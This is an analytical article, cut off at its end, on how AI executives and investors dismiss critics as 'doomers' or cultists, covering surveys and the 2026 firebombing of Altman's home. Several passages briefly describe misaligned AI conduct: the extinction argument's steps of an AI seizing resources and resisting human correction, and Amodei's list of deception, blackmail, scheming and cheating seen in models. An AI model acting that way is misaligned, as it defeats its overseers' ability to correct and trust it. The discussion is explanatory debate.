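# How AI company leaders use the "doomer" label and question their critics' funding

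## The critics, the companies and where the word "doomer" came from

The few companies that train the most capable AI models are usually called frontier labs. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, these companies have faced critics who want governments to regulate them or stop their work altogether. Many of these critics fear existential risk, meaning that AI might kill everyone or permanently take control from humans. Lab leaders, along with allied investors, chipmakers and government officials, have responded partly with arguments about the technology and partly with remarks about the critics. They have said that critics are "doomers" or members of a cult, that a rival is paying them, or that they spread fear to bring about rules that shut out smaller competitors. How well founded these remarks are depends on who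 makes them and which critics they are about.

### The critics

Some critics want frontier development to stop, at least for a time. PauseAI, which has branches in the United States and Britain, campaigns to pause progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever a person can do. Stop AI opposes superintelligence, a system more intelligent than humans in every domain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, is known for mathematical work on making advanced AI safe and now argues that nobody should build superintelligence. The title of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, fairly summarizes his position.

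These halt advocates are few. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, as saying that its protests are often very small because people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike, one of them outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Halt advocates also tend to distrust all the labs equally. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI's American branch, told Transformer that people in AI safety who sort the companies into good guys and bad guys are missing that they are all in the same race.

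Reform advocates want AI labs to stay in business but follow rules. Encode lobbies for AI legislation, and The Midas Project, a watchdog, checks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. A larger, quieter group of people inside labs, ministries and think tanks shares their outlook. Transformer credits this "inside game" with much of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded, and with some of the testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Reformers have their own reasons for wanting to be distinguished from protesters. The researcher Anton Leicht has argued that a popular movement would expose reasonable safety organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters".

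Other critics think the talk of extinction is itself part of the problem. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models. She and others in the AI ethics camp care about biased facial recognition, surveillance, the treatment of workers and the environmental cost of data centres. *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions published by Texas Public Radio in September 2026, reports that some of them think a hypothetical superintelligence distracts people from holding companies to account now. They want regulation too, but mocking fears of a robot takeover doesn't address their concerns.

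Critics and companies have become harder to tell apart lately. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause, and some lab heads also called for a slower pace.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

Lab leaders had shared the critics' worry before 2026. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by the time The New York Times published *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. The preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the center wanted to make it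 common knowledge how many experts had such concerns.

The signatures that matter most here are those of people who were running AI companies. The titles below are those in the Center's list.

| Company | Signatories |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman (chief executive), Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist), Mira Murati (chief technology officer), John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba (co-founders) |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis (chief executive), Shane Legg (co-founder and chief AGI scientist), Lila Ibrahim (chief operating officer) |
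| Anthropic | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president) |
| xAI | Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu (co-founders) |
| Microsoft | Kevin Scott (chief technology officer), Eric Horvitz (chief scientific officer) |
| Inflection AI | Mustafa Suleyman (chief executive) |

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders had not signed the statement, and IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) singles out Yann LeCun, then the head of Meta's AI research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with LeCun, signed it.

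The 2023 statement contains no probability, date or policy, so a person could sign it and oppose a particular AI bill in 2025 without contradiction. Signing also didn't mean setting present harms aside. In the same press release, the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address the damage that AI was already doing. But signatories can't easily dismiss the worry afterwards as a fringe belief, or as a symptom of something wrong with the people who hold it.

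### From peak oil to p(doom)

People used "doomer" both to describe themselves and to disparage others before the word had much to do with AI. Wiktionary's first definition is a person who believes that dwindling oil will inevitably bring a severe recession and then a Malthusian catastrophe, in which population outruns resources. By 2008 people on internet forums about peak oil were calling themselves doomers, sometimes cheerfully. One of them, a US Army Ranger named Chris Lisle, advised his fellow doomers to "adopt a positive attitude". A year later David Holmgren, a writer on sustainable farming, observed that others were applying the label to people who warned of famine and war.

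In September 2018 an anonymous 4chan user posted a cartoon of "the Doomer", a depressed 23-year-old with "no hope of career advancement", according to Know Your Meme. He was one of a family of caricatures whose names all rhymed with "boomer". The word then entered the climate debate. Jonathan Franzen's 2019 New Yorker essay, which argued against the hope of averting catastrophe, spread it to people who had never seen the cartoon. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked "doomist" writing because he said it led to inaction, and he complained that doomers had given up. In that sense, the word is an odd fit for AI critics who lobby legislators and stand outside offices with placards.

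The word "doomer" became common in AI after ChatGPT's release. Matteo Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (The Atlantic, 2025) says the doomers "went mainstream practically overnight" in 2022, when the chatbot moved the idea of a machine takeover from films into serious public discussion. Hostile use of the word followed within months. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, from spring 2023, already accuses doomers of a money motive. It describes the worst as those who make a career and an income out of "AI panic", and gives Yudkowsky and the technology critic Tristan Harris as examples. It also criticizes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for using the apocalypse to market the company's products.

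The term "P(doom)", meaning a person's stated probability that AI ends in catastrophe, spread around the same time. It probably goes back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI risk, and it became widely known in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. In a survey that year, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within a century. Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95%, and Amodei said 25% in September 2025. Altman and Hassabis have said only "more than zero", LeCun has said less than 0.01%, and the investor Marc Andreessen has said zero. These figures aren't really comparable, because some people mean extinction and others a very bad outcome, some mean within ten years and others within a hundred, and some assume that AGI gets built. They do show that the labs'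 opponents aren't the only people who give high estimates.

So "doomer" can mean at least three things. It can mean someone who thinks extinction plausible enough to be worth some sacrifice to prevent, which describes everyone who signed the 2023 statement, including Altman. It can mean someone who thinks extinction likely, as Yudkowsky does. Or, as in the climate debate, it can mean someone who thinks the end is certain and resistance pointless, a view that hardly anyone in the AI debate holds. A speaker who means the first group can leave an audience picturing the third. The label can also mislead because many of these people are keen on technology other than AI, as *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry on the reference site AISafety.info, points out. The entry also lists alternatives proposed by Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, though they have not caught on: "AGI-wary" for people who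 put the risk at 2–20%, "AGI-alarmed" for 20–80% and "AGI-grim" for anything higher.

Few people call themselves doomers. Some in the safety community use the word without malice, as shorthand for a cluster of beliefs. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, an overview written for that community, uses "Doomer" for people like Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy, another prominent pessimist, who would stop advanced AI research until somebody has worked out how to make it safe. Journalists have adopted the word too. Garrison Lovely uses it throughout Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an extract from an article he wrote for MIT Technology Review, though he grants that many of the people it describes would rather call themselves advocates for AI safety.

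Others object to the label and to the p(doom) estimates that go with it. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argues that such talk turns doomers into a single group, which opponents can dismiss as soon as one member makes a bad argument. A related worry is that the label turns an opinion that should be open to new evidence into a fixed identity. One practical reply is that outsiders have to call these people something, and the movement has never settled on a name it likes. Yudkowsky gave up "AI safety" once it had come to cover work he thought irrelevant, and proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, but few people adopted it.

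But Palladium magazine has published an example of what King fears. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, by Ben Landau-Taylor, who has spent years around the AI safety community, doesn't separate halting AI development from reforming it. It treats the doomers as one movement whose members agree on little except slowing AI down to buy time. One reader from that community objected to the talk of a single doomer movement. Another wrote that the essay far overstates how much policy organisations are working towards a pause, and that they more often want transparency, more safety research and the groundwork for international agreements, which they would want regardless of the pace of development.

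### Effective altruism

People who use the word "doomer" often use "effective altruist" alongside it. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose members try to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. It focused on global poverty at first. Many of its thinkers came to believe that preventing rare but enormous disasters (engineered pandemics, nuclear war, an AI that escapes control) would do even more good, because such a disaster would also prevent the lives of all the generations that might have followed. Its donors therefore fund a good deal of AI safety work, notably through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky founded.

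Effective altruism (EA) has ties to the labs as well as to their critics. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Texas Public Radio describes her brother Dario as "considered to be aligned" with the movement, which reflects his reputation but doesn't establish that he is a member. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also supported EA. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he is serving 25 years. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning about superintelligence, a Defense Department post promised "Americanism, not effective altruism".

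"Effective altruist" is a loose description of AI's critics. Many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals and have no particular view about AI, and a researcher can take a grant from an EA donor without belonging to the movement. Texas Public Radio distinguishes effective altruists, who provide the money, from "safetyists", who do the research and campaigning, but it lists Yudkowsky, a researcher and campaigner, with the effective altruists.

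### Who is speaking

The people who use these labels differ in what they stand to gain and in what they have said before. Greg Brockman is the president and a co-founder of OpenAI. Someone in his position has seen what the company's unreleased models can do, and outsiders can check what he says about the risks against the company's publications and the statement Altman signed in 2023.

Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, supplies chips to most AI developers, so it profits whichever lab is ahead and would lose sales if they all slowed down. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts him with Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity. Huang calls that warning nonsense, but some of the firms that use his chips disagree with him, so the industry is not united on the danger.

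Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, holds stakes in many young companies, for which the fixed cost of complying with a new rule is a heavier burden than it is for OpenAI or Google. In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he called fears of existential risk overblown, and he has held that view since.

In 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, announced that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The statement was an opinion about a product launch, as it would have been from an investor, but because Sacks advised the president, it also signaled which warnings the government meant to act on. Officials therefore need the most evidence when they use the word.

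Some people hold more than one of these roles. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he went to Washington. Brockman, Andreessen and Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz founded Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates). It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer, to back candidates who favour the industry's agenda and oppose those who don't.

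## Calling critics doomers and cultists

On 6 June 2023, a week after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, the investor Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In it, Andreessen (2023) called the worry about AI a moral panic and said that "AI risk" had become a cult. He told the podcaster Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*.

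Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spent much of 2026 attacking predictions of disaster. Yann LeCun compared the people who make such predictions to a cult while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist. Executives at other labs, including Chris Lehane of OpenAI, use this language too.

### One word for several claims

People get called "doomers" for at least four opinions: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, that companies should stop developing it, that governments should regulate it, and that it will destroy a great many jobs. None of these follows from another. Gebru wants regulation but thinks talk of extinction is a distraction. Altman signed the extinction statement and kept developing AI. Amodei has warned of heavy job losses and wants some binding rules, yet he runs a frontier lab. Rebutting one of the four opinions therefore does little to rebut the others.

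Andreessen uses "doomer" for three of these groups in a single essay. He calls extinction "the first and original AI doomer risk", people who worry that chatbots will spread hate speech and misinformation another "kind of doomer", and people who expect mass unemployment "automation-kills-jobs doomers". He knows the groups don't get along, since he describes how annoyed the extinction camp was when others took over its terminology. But the shared name makes it easy to mistake evidence against one group's claim for evidence against another's. His best evidence is about jobs. Pundits forecast mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. That is a fair reason to doubt the next forecast of mass unemployment, but it has no bearing on whether people could control a machine smarter than they are.

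Huang merges claims in the same way. On the No Priors podcast in January 2026, he said that "very well respected people who have painted a doomer narrative" had done a lot of damage, as PC Gamer reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*. But he also granted that such people say a lot of very sensible things. He complained that 90% of the messaging was about the end of the world, which he said scares people out of investing in AI that would be safer and more useful.

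By the spring Huang was blunter. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) covers his interview with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank. He called it "ridiculous" to scare people into believing that AI threatens humanity's existence, will destroy democracy or will eliminate half of entry-level jobs. He attributed these predictions to chief executives who "adopt a God complex" when they get the job. He named nobody, but Ma points out that the prediction about half of entry-level office jobs is Amodei's. Huang's evidence again concerned only employment. He cited his own estimate that AI had created more than half a million jobs, and figures from the hiring site Indeed that show rising demand for software engineers.

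In July 2026 Huang told Axios that the end of humanity and the loss of half of American jobs were both "complete nonsense". He also suggested that some companies raise safety concerns to get favourable rules. "Doomerism" in that article is the reporter's word, and "doomsayers" in the May article is Ma's. Huang himself has said "doomer narrative", but journalists have applied the label to him and his targets more often than he has used it in these interviews.

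His main objection each time is that the warnings lead graduates to avoid software engineering, investors to hold back, and companies to hesitate to use the tools. He may be right, and these effects would be worth knowing about even if the warnings had some merit. But the harm that comes from repeating a forecast isn't evidence that the forecast is false. In July he also urged policymakers not to restrict the technology on the basis of scenarios that haven't materialized. That is sensible advice for most products, since a regulator can see the first injuries and act. For extinction it amounts to advice never to act, which makes sense only to someone who has already decided that the risk is negligible.

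### From a forecast to a temperament

If a critic says there is a one in five chance of catastrophe, somebody could show that the estimate is too high or too low. Calling the critic a "doomer" naturally leads people to ask what is wrong with the critic instead. Huang's "God complex" and Andreessen's "hysterical" and "paranoia" have the same effect.

LeCun has gone furthest in this direction. In posts that The Decoder covers in *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, he wrote that pessimists "just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate". He was reacting to messages that another user had shared from PauseAI's Discord server, an online chat group. The people who wrote them described months of grief, or trouble sleeping and eating. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, added that he sometimes heard from people who had stopped saving for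 retirement because they expected AI to kill them within 10 to 20 years.

The distress looks real, and anyone who spreads a frightening forecast carelessly is partly responsible for it. But people would also lose sleep over a true forecast of disaster, so the messages don't show whether the belief is right. "Giving up" also describes only some of the people LeCun was writing about. He went on to complain about a small number of radicals with rich donors and real influence over regulators, whom he thought it necessary to oppose. Those people are lobbying and plainly haven't given up, but the label "doomer" covers them as well as the people in despair.

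LeCun has also called a lab chief a doomer. Asked about Amodei on Threads, he answered, "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'." The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports that he allowed two explanations, both defects of character: Amodei was dishonest or morally corrupt, or he had a "huge superiority complex". LeCun left out a third possibility, that a person might expect others to build AGI whatever he does and prefer to be among those building it. That reasoning may be self-serving, but one can argue with it.

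### What "cult" adds

Calling a group a cult implies that its members believe on faith, so evidence won't change their minds and outsiders needn't offer any. It also undermines the members' credentials, because agreement among ten experts is much weaker evidence if they got their conclusion from a cult than if each reached it separately.

Andreessen had to explain why people who had helped invent the technology were signing warnings about it, and his essay gives three reasons. He suggests that some of them dramatize their guilt to claim credit for the importance of their work, as John von Neumann said of Robert Oppenheimer after the atomic bomb. Others, he says, are "paid to be doomers". He also argues that "AI risk" has become a Californian cult that has "pulled in" industry experts and wealthy donors. He mentions Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family, though he allows that many cults are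 harmless. His evidence includes a link to a LessWrong post in which a former insider describes her time around MIRI and a sister organisation. Her testimony concerns one Bay Area community and is not evidence about Hinton in Toronto or Hassabis in London.

Andreessen then takes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of the world, and inserts AI into it in square brackets. The definition partly fits, since people who fear superintelligence do expect it to change everything. But in most millenarian stories the disaster brings in a purified world where the faithful are rewarded, while Yudkowsky expects a disaster that kills everyone, including those who predicted it, and he wants to prevent it. Andreessen has to write in "AI bans" as the purified world, and the only reward he can offer believers is the satisfaction of having been right. His own account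 of AI is closer to millenarianism, since it promises an infinitely loving tutor for every child and "a material utopia". Chollet was more even-handed, calling both doomers and "singularitarians", who expect AI to bring abundance, the same sort of end-times cult.

The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, shares its conclusion and sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone. But he noticed that Andreessen, who had promised to take the arguments on their merits, turns mostly to name-calling in the section headed "Will AI Kill Us All?" He also objected that Andreessen treats Yudkowsky, the most extreme figure available, as typical of AI's critics.

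"Mostly" is the right word, because Andreessen does make one argument. AI is mathematics and code, he says. It isn't alive, evolution gave it no drives, so it has no goals and won't want to kill anyone, any more than a toaster will. Whether this is an answer depends on what the other side claims, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set that out in order. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.)

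1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want from a machine, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold.
2. Whatever its final goal, a capable system will find certain intermediate goals useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
3. A system that can improve itself may become far more intelligent than people in a short time.
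4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it will resist, because correction would stop it reaching its goal.
5. By then it will be able to outmanoeuvre them.

The argument requires a system that pursues objectives, which companies now build on purpose, but the system doesn't have to be alive or hate anybody. Andreessen could still attack any of the steps, and the third is contentious, but his toaster comparison doesn't refute the argument.

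LeCun made better arguments. At a press event in Paris on 13 June 2023, he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", Fortune (2023) reported. TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview that also notes his comparison of existential fears to an "apocalyptic cult", gives his reasons. He said that nobody would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it and hope, and that engineers will make AI safe as they did airliners, over decades. He argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, which belongs to social species with hierarchies, and gave orangutans as an example of clever animals that dominate nobody. He also said designers can hard-wire objectives so that a system cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. TIME's editors noted that the trial and error that made flying safe killed thousands of passengers. The dispute is over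 whether AI allows for such trial and error, since the other side thinks the first disaster with superintelligence might leave no chance to try again.

LeCun has since left Meta. By the time of *Learning Abstractions* (2026), his published conversation with Manyika, he was executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

### Amodei's "doomerism"

Amodei, whom LeCun called a doomer, himself asks people who discuss AI risks to avoid "doomerism". He makes the request early in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on those risks published on 26 January 2026. He means the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more generally "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He says that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024, and that they caused a backlash by sounding like religion or science fiction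 and calling for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

By that definition Amodei isn't a doomer, because he thinks the odds of coming through are good. In this essay at least, he responds to the label by keeping it in use but narrowing it to exclude himself. "Quasi-religious" is also a milder form of the cult charge, and he names no one in the passage, so readers can't check whether the charge is fair. He uses some religious language himself, writing that humanity faces a "rite of passage" that will test "who we are as a species".

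Unlike Andreessen, Amodei goes on to answer the argument. He rejects the idea that AI can't go wrong because people train it to obey, and points to deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating that researchers have already seen in AI models. The pessimists argue, in a version of instrumental convergence, that a model trained on many tasks will learn that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, apply that lesson in the world, and end up disempowering people. Amodei objects that they mistake a loose argument about incentives for proof, and that they assume a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency. Anthropic's researchers find that models are messier than that and pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from.

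But he accepts a weaker version, in which models behave strangely for many reasons and some of that behaviour will be persistent and destructive. The danger grows as models become more capable. A model might learn to rebel from science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat everyone else. He concludes that misalignment, the failure of an AI system to share its makers' aims, is a real risk but neither inevitable nor probable from first principles.

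Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the opening passage does harm anyway. His *On The Adolescence of Technology* accuses Amodei of narrowing the range of possible actions and "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". He has a point about the effect. Officials and investors who dismiss every warning can now quote the head of a safety-minded lab describing people more worried than he is as quasi-religious, and some of them will describe Amodei the same way.

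### What can be said for the words

Andreessen's passage on extinction is strongest where he asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how we would know that we were getting into a danger zone. A prediction that AI will someday kill everyone, with no date or warning signs, can't be disproved by another year in which nothing happens, and nobody would be alive to confirm it. Someone who keeps the same belief whatever happens does resemble a believer more than a forecaster.

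This counts against the bare prediction more than the reasoning behind it. Researchers can test whether models deceive the people who supervise them, and Amodei's list of bad behaviour comes partly from such tests. One can also ask what would prove the other side wrong. Andreessen does not say what would persuade him that a machine had goals of its own, and in the same essay he writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

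Some gloomy forecasts have also failed. The first people to call themselves doomers expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society, and the jobs forecasts Andreessen cites were wrong for the decades he discusses. A long run of failures should make anyone more careful with the next prediction. But Andreessen draws his history from the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old panics about new technology, and Jacobs asked where in the archive to find the people who predicted bad outcomes and were right. Optimists have been wrong too. TIME reported LeCun's view that large language models were a fad that would soon hit a dead end. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing almost all their coding to these models.

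Some critics of AI do use religious language, and they would do better without it, but they aren't the only ones who use it. Minutes before Huang criticized the doomer narrative on No Priors, he told the hosts that "God AI" would probably arrive someday, on "biblical scales".

### Whether the worry comes from a sect

If concern about AI were a belief held mainly by a small group, it should be less common among people outside that group. A survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a rough test of this. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and only 9% worked on AI safety. Field reports that 78% agreed or strongly agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (his table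 has 77%), and that only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

Of these people, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the second step of the extinction argument above, or had heard only its name. Even so, 51% thought that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. They can hardly have got the idea from literature they hadn't read, but they may have picked it up from films and newspapers.

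In the same survey, however, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned, at least a fifth of the sample must have held both that view and the view that the risks are overstated. It is reasonable to hold both, but neither "doomer" nor its opposites describe people who do.

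Field also found that people who knew the safety concepts were less inclined to call the risks overstated, and he suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation is weak (−0.23), and a sceptic could argue that spending time with the literature converts people. People who were already worried may also have been more likely to read it. Field also gave respondents short passages to read, ranging from a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to an ordinary news story, but none clearly changed anyone's mind.

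The sample is a poor basis for saying what "experts" think. Only one in ten replied, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. Field also sent the survey to fellows of the Cambridge safety programme he belonged to and to about 20 of his own contacts. He isn't neutral, either, since he writes that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic. Someone could also agree that researchers "should be concerned" while thinking extinction very unlikely and a halt absurd. The survey makes it hard to believe that only a sect worries about catastrophe, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's view is common.

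### Where the two sides part

Someone could still say that pessimists have a different attitude to life and use arguments to justify it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong offer some evidence on this in *Why They Disagree* (2026), which first appeared in December 2025 and has since been revised. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, and used several language models to break what guests said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises. They sorted the premises into five kinds: claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. Then they paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else.

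They had 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on extinction. For both extinction and jobs, the table compares how often each kind of claim was a root disagreement with how often it appeared among the premises.

| Kind of claim | Extinction: share of root disagreements | Extinction: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
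| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

The two sides mostly disagree about how AI works and what will happen, and comparatively little about what is good. An earlier project, in which experts on both sides debated each other for months, had a similar result. The experts hardly converged, and their remaining disagreement was about causes and forecasts. Pessimists also gave slightly more premises per conclusion than optimists did (5.85 against 5.47), which one wouldn't expect of people who think belief is enough. But many sects have elaborate doctrines, and Koçak and colleagues note that they analysed what speakers said, which may not be why the speakers believe it.

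In their summary, the extinction debate is about whether AI is a designed object whose behaviour its makers can anticipate or something that develops abilities they did not foresee. The jobs debate is about whether technology will keep creating new work, as it has in the past. The comparison between the columns bears on the "doomer" label because a person can be pessimistic about one question and optimistic about the other without contradiction, and evidence that settles one does not affect the other.

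The study has obvious weaknesses. It relies on the guests of one podcast, who are articulate people chosen by one man. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 200 extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this tested only the extraction, not the later classification of disagreements, which language models also did.

### One argument, premise by premise

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, fits the "doomer" label as well as anyone. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence and, according to Field, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. He explained his reasoning on Fridman's podcast, and Koçak and colleagues list eight of his premises. He concludes that people can't solve the problem of controlling superintelligence in the long run, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

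| Premise | Kind | Does "doomer" or "cultist" answer it? | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible | Fact | No | Nothing; it is true |
| Controlling a superintelligence for ever is like building a "perpetual safety machine" | Definition | No | Showing that the analogy fails, since no law of physics forbids safety |
| AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves, and will meet malicious people | Forecast | Slightly: it may lower our trust in the forecaster | Evidence that progress will be gradual enough for safety work to keep up |
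| With existential risks there is no second chance | Fact | No | A way to recover from serious failures |
| Guaranteeing safety means writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more | Cause | No | Showing that a system can have bugs without being deadly |
| Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely (unstated, but the argument needs it) | Fact | No | A counterexample, which is unlikely |
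| Mathematical proof that a program is correct never reaches complete certainty, least of all if the program rewrites itself | Fact | No | An argument that less than complete certainty is enough |
| A self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere, so no guarantee about it will hold | Cause | No | A way to confine the system |

LeCun disagrees with this argument and responded to it in his own appearance on the podcast. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, thinks that many good AI systems would keep a bad one in check, making failures recoverable, and says that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures. Koçak and colleagues compared the two men and found that both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether progress will be gradual, whether failures will be recoverable and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies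 to a disaster that nobody survives. LeCun's remarks about cults and depression don't address any of these questions.

Yampolskiy's argument is weaker than it looks. Nobody can guarantee that a dam or an airliner will be safe forever, and people build both. To get from "no guarantee" to "don't build it", he needs to show that a failure is likely and that it would kill everyone, and the listed premises support the second claim better than the first. They certainly don't justify his figure of 99%. A listener who finds that figure far too confident for the reasoning behind it has grounds to suspect that it partly reflects his temperament. Calling him a "doomer" on those grounds is probably the fairest use of the word, and it requires the listener to go through the premises first.

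## Blaming critics' words for violence

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. It set a gate on fire, and security staff put the fire out before anyone was hurt. Within days a lab executive, a White House official and a newsletter writer had each linked the attack to warnings about AI. Unlike the accusations of cultishness and despair, this one is about how warnings affect the people who hear them, so it would matter even if the people giving the warnings were sane, sincere and right.

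### The attack and the criminal case

Less than an hour after the fire, authorities say, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a Houston suburb, went to OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) reports that police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene. Prosecutors say he told security guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. They also say he carried a document with the names and addresses of AI executives, a threat against Altman, and encouragement for others to continue his "work". A federal complaint cited in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) quotes him on "our impending extinction".

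California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. According to El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026), the state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison. Federal prosecutors also charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and using explosives against property. He pleaded not guilty in the state case on 5 May.

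Diamond Ward, the defendant's public defender, calls the attack a property crime at most and says he was in acute psychosis. Courthouse News reported that she told a judge he began seeing a psychiatrist in February and has more than one diagnosis, while the prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins says he targeted Altman, and the FBI's acting head in San Francisco called the attack planned. Hotel records are consistent with some planning. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he first checked into a hotel in the city on 6 April. In June the police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the hotel to ask for a late checkout for him, because they thought she might have helped.

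At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment instead of prosecution. Ward said she was not pursuing it for the time being. The judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At that hearing, prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. As of 8 July, no court had decided whether he carried out the attack, or why.

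### What he wrote, and where

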